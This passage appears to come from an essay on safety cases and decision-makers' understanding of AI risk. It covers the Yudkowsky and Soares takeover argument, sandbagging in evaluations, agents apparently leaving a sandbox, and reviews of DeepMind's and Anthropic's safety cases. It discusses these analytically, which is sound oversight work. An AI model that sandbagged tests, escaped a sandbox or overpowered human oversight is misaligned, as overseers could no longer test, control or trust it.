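| Doesn't exist yet but is of a known kind | Earlier systems, tests of components, mature theory | Whether the argument is reasonable by the standards of theory and precedent | An unbuilt reactor of an established type |
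| Has no precedent | Analogies, the history of comparable changes, theoretical arguments | The quality of the reasoning and of the process that led people to agree | A machine far more intelligent than people |

Simplifications matter in every row of the table, but they become harder to check further down. If the developer assumes that a sensor responds instantly, an engineer can measure the delay and say whether it matters. For an unprecedented system, the whole account depends on simplifications that experts dispute. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend putting more effort into examining the simplifications, asking what each one stands for and whether anyone has argued, rather than merely asserted, that it is close enough to the truth.

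They place their robotics company in the third row and say it got there by engineering additional controls. They find this encouraging because licensing authorities regularly make critical decisions about unbuilt systems. They also suggest changing the design or the decision to make better evidence available. For instance, the director could connect the network to the sensors for a year without letting it control anything, and record when it would have acted. This would give her evidence from the real plant before anyone's safety depended on the network.

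The classification barely reflects whether anyone understands a system's mechanism, so an opaque network and a well-understood program can appear in the same row. It also fits sandbagging badly. A sandbagging model is an existing system that people can test as often as they like. For the second row, Barrett and colleagues worry mainly about extrapolating beyond the tested range, but a sandbagging model's results are misleading within that range too. A decision-maker who suspects sandbagging should treat the evidence as weaker than the row suggests.

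Gradual deployment also assumes that people will survive the early failures and learn from them. Barrett and colleagues' other trial case was an argument that this assumption is false.

### An argument about a machine nobody has built

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anyone built it with current techniques. They propose an international treaty to prevent this. Barrett and colleagues tried out their method on the book because the stakes and the uncertainty are both extreme. They reconstructed the argument as four claims:

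1. Current techniques can produce a superintelligence.
2. Its goals would not include human survival.
3. It would overpower human oversight.
4. The first lethal failure would be final, so nobody could learn from it.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If a head of government gave the first claim a probability of 0.8, and each later claim 0.8 assuming the earlier ones were true, the conclusion would have a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

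Barrett and colleagues note that the argument could be a top claim or a defeater for the claim that advanced AI will be safe enough. As a top claim, it needs strong evidence for all four parts, whereas as a defeater it only has to be credible enough that nobody can dismiss it. A leader who saw a 1 in 20 chance of human extinction would reject the book's conclusion, but could hardly accept a safety case for building a superintelligence, because that risk is far too high.

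#### What the team could assess

The team made the most progress on the decision. It found that the book says much more about the danger than about why a treaty is the best response or why governments must sign it now. The book also assumes that developers will keep using current training methods, and it leaves out other catastrophes, such as people using less capable AI to do great harm.

The team considered whether each choice was reversible. A country could sign and later withdraw, or refuse and later sign. But if the book is right, signing later is no longer an option once someone builds the machine. Wrongly signing and wrongly refusing are therefore less alike than they appear in the team's list, though a long halt could also cause deaths if it delayed medical discoveries.

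The team thought it could describe today's AI systems, at least in general terms, and the political system in which countries compete to develop them. It could also compare the proposed treaty with existing treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. These comparisons are evidence about whether treaties work, so they are relevant to the decision even if nobody can describe a superintelligence.

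#### What it could not assess

A future superintelligence and the conditions in which people would use it were much harder to describe. Some evidence about its goals comes from experiments in which simple AI agents learned the wrong goal and pursued it in new surroundings. The team acknowledged that experts dispute whether those results apply to large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.

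The team also looked for felicitous falsehoods and accepted all four of its candidates, although it thought one might not hold in the future. This seems too generous. One candidate was that people should model current AI as a system whose full set of learned goals nobody can inspect or list. The team argued that the necessary tools don't exist and that behavioural tests would be inadequate, but these are reasons to think the statement is true, and a felicitous falsehood has to be false. Another was that people should model AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as seeking power. The book's critics deny something close to this, so the team should have recorded it as a claim that needs evidence.

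The team did not write a Personal Understanding Statement for this case. It suspected that nobody could dismiss all the significant objections to the argument, which would rule out an ordinary assessment of residual doubt. It was also concerned that people don't weigh very large numbers of deaths in proportion to their size, so leaders might need new tests of whether they had understood the stakes.

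Barrett and colleagues conclude that their method was a helpful structure even here. The trial supports that modest claim, because the method separated disputes about treaties from disputes about machines. The trial doesn't show how a head of government could understand enough to decide. But a leader who admits to being unable to understand such a machine has still learned something useful, because that inability is a reason to be cautious about building one.

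### When old categories fail

Everyone may also be reasoning with the wrong concepts. In the 1950s Hannah Arendt wrote that people had tried to understand totalitarianism as a familiar evil, such as tyranny, and had missed what was new about it. She distinguished this preliminary understanding from true understanding. Bloomfield uses her work to correct a weakness he sees in Elgin's theory, which is that people who have reached reflective equilibrium may be reluctant to accept an idea that would upset it. He uses "rupture" for a moment when established categories fail, and he wants people to acknowledge the rupture before trying to make everything fit again.

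In the Understanding Basis, Barrett and colleagues address rupture with prompts about pathological coherence and explicit claims about how the system should behave in future. The claims are more useful because people find it easier to explain away an anomaly if they never said what they expected. The director could write down that the network will never ignore a set of readings it has already acted on. If it does, she should stop using it until someone can explain why, even if the developer offers to retrain it by Friday.

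Barrett and colleagues think the Hugging Face incident looks more like a security engineering problem than a new conceptual one, though they say people should remain open to the possibility that their concepts are inadequate. They may well be right, but security engineering is a familiar category, and Arendt warns against reaching for one too quickly. If OpenAI had written down beforehand that its agents could not leave the sandbox, it would at least have had to admit that it had misunderstood either the agents or the sandbox, whatever repairs it then made.

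Arendt's idea doesn't include a way to distinguish a rupture from an ordinary surprise. Engineers who abandoned their theories after every odd reading would never finish a plant. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance which few surprises would be serious enough to stop work.

### What AI developers currently show

The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case is the most detailed public example of outsiders testing an AI developer's argument with methods from nuclear power and aviation. The case didn't define "severe harm", and the reviewers also found its scope unclear. They couldn't tell whether the "model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's about 185,000 employees. DeepMind also hadn't described what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

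The reviewers judged DeepMind's tests to be weak evidence that the model lacked dangerous abilities, and noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. They concluded that behavioural tests of a black box cannot alone give enough assurance for a decision with such serious possible consequences. They also thought that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any scheming. In 2012, for example, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

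DeepMind's document shows that its authors had thought carefully about scheming and were open about some objections, but not whether the executives who released Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the argument. The reviewers recommend looking for evidence of understanding, but they had little contact with DeepMind and so could judge little beyond the text.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed at least two of Anthropic's risk reports, including one in March 2026 on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has built its safety policy around such reports since February, according to its April 2026 page "Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy". The reviewers of DeepMind's case say they had less contact with the developer than METR did. Closer contact is valuable because a reviewer can ask staff what would change their minds and see whether they have an answer.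 But even a very favourable review would mainly be evidence that the authors and reviewers understood the risk, and the executive who approves the model might have read only the summary.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that standards for cars and aircraft specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires, but that no such standard exists for the most advanced AI. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves, and reviewers have no accepted standard to check safety cases against. The paper also examines a small, seven-component part of an argument about cyberattacks. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole, people would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. This calculation assumes that the components are independent, and an argument with several separate lines of support might justify more confidence overall.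 Even so, few people could honestly claim 99.3 per cent confidence in a prediction about how criminals will use a new model.

Companies that buy these models have even less information. According to Barrett and colleagues, AI developers don't supply the component safety cases that are normal in other safety-critical industries, where a supplier states the conditions under which its claims hold and how its product can fail. A robotics company that wants to use a coding agent therefore has to work out for itself what it can safely rely on.

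In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs continue. A safety case at that stage can still affect what the company builds, but it is difficult to make because people can test the partly trained model and not the model it will become. The proposal would produce evidence of understanding only if the person who authorises the next stage had to do more than receive the document. They could be asked to predict the next set of test results and say which result would make them stop, and someone outside the company could then compare the answers with what happened.
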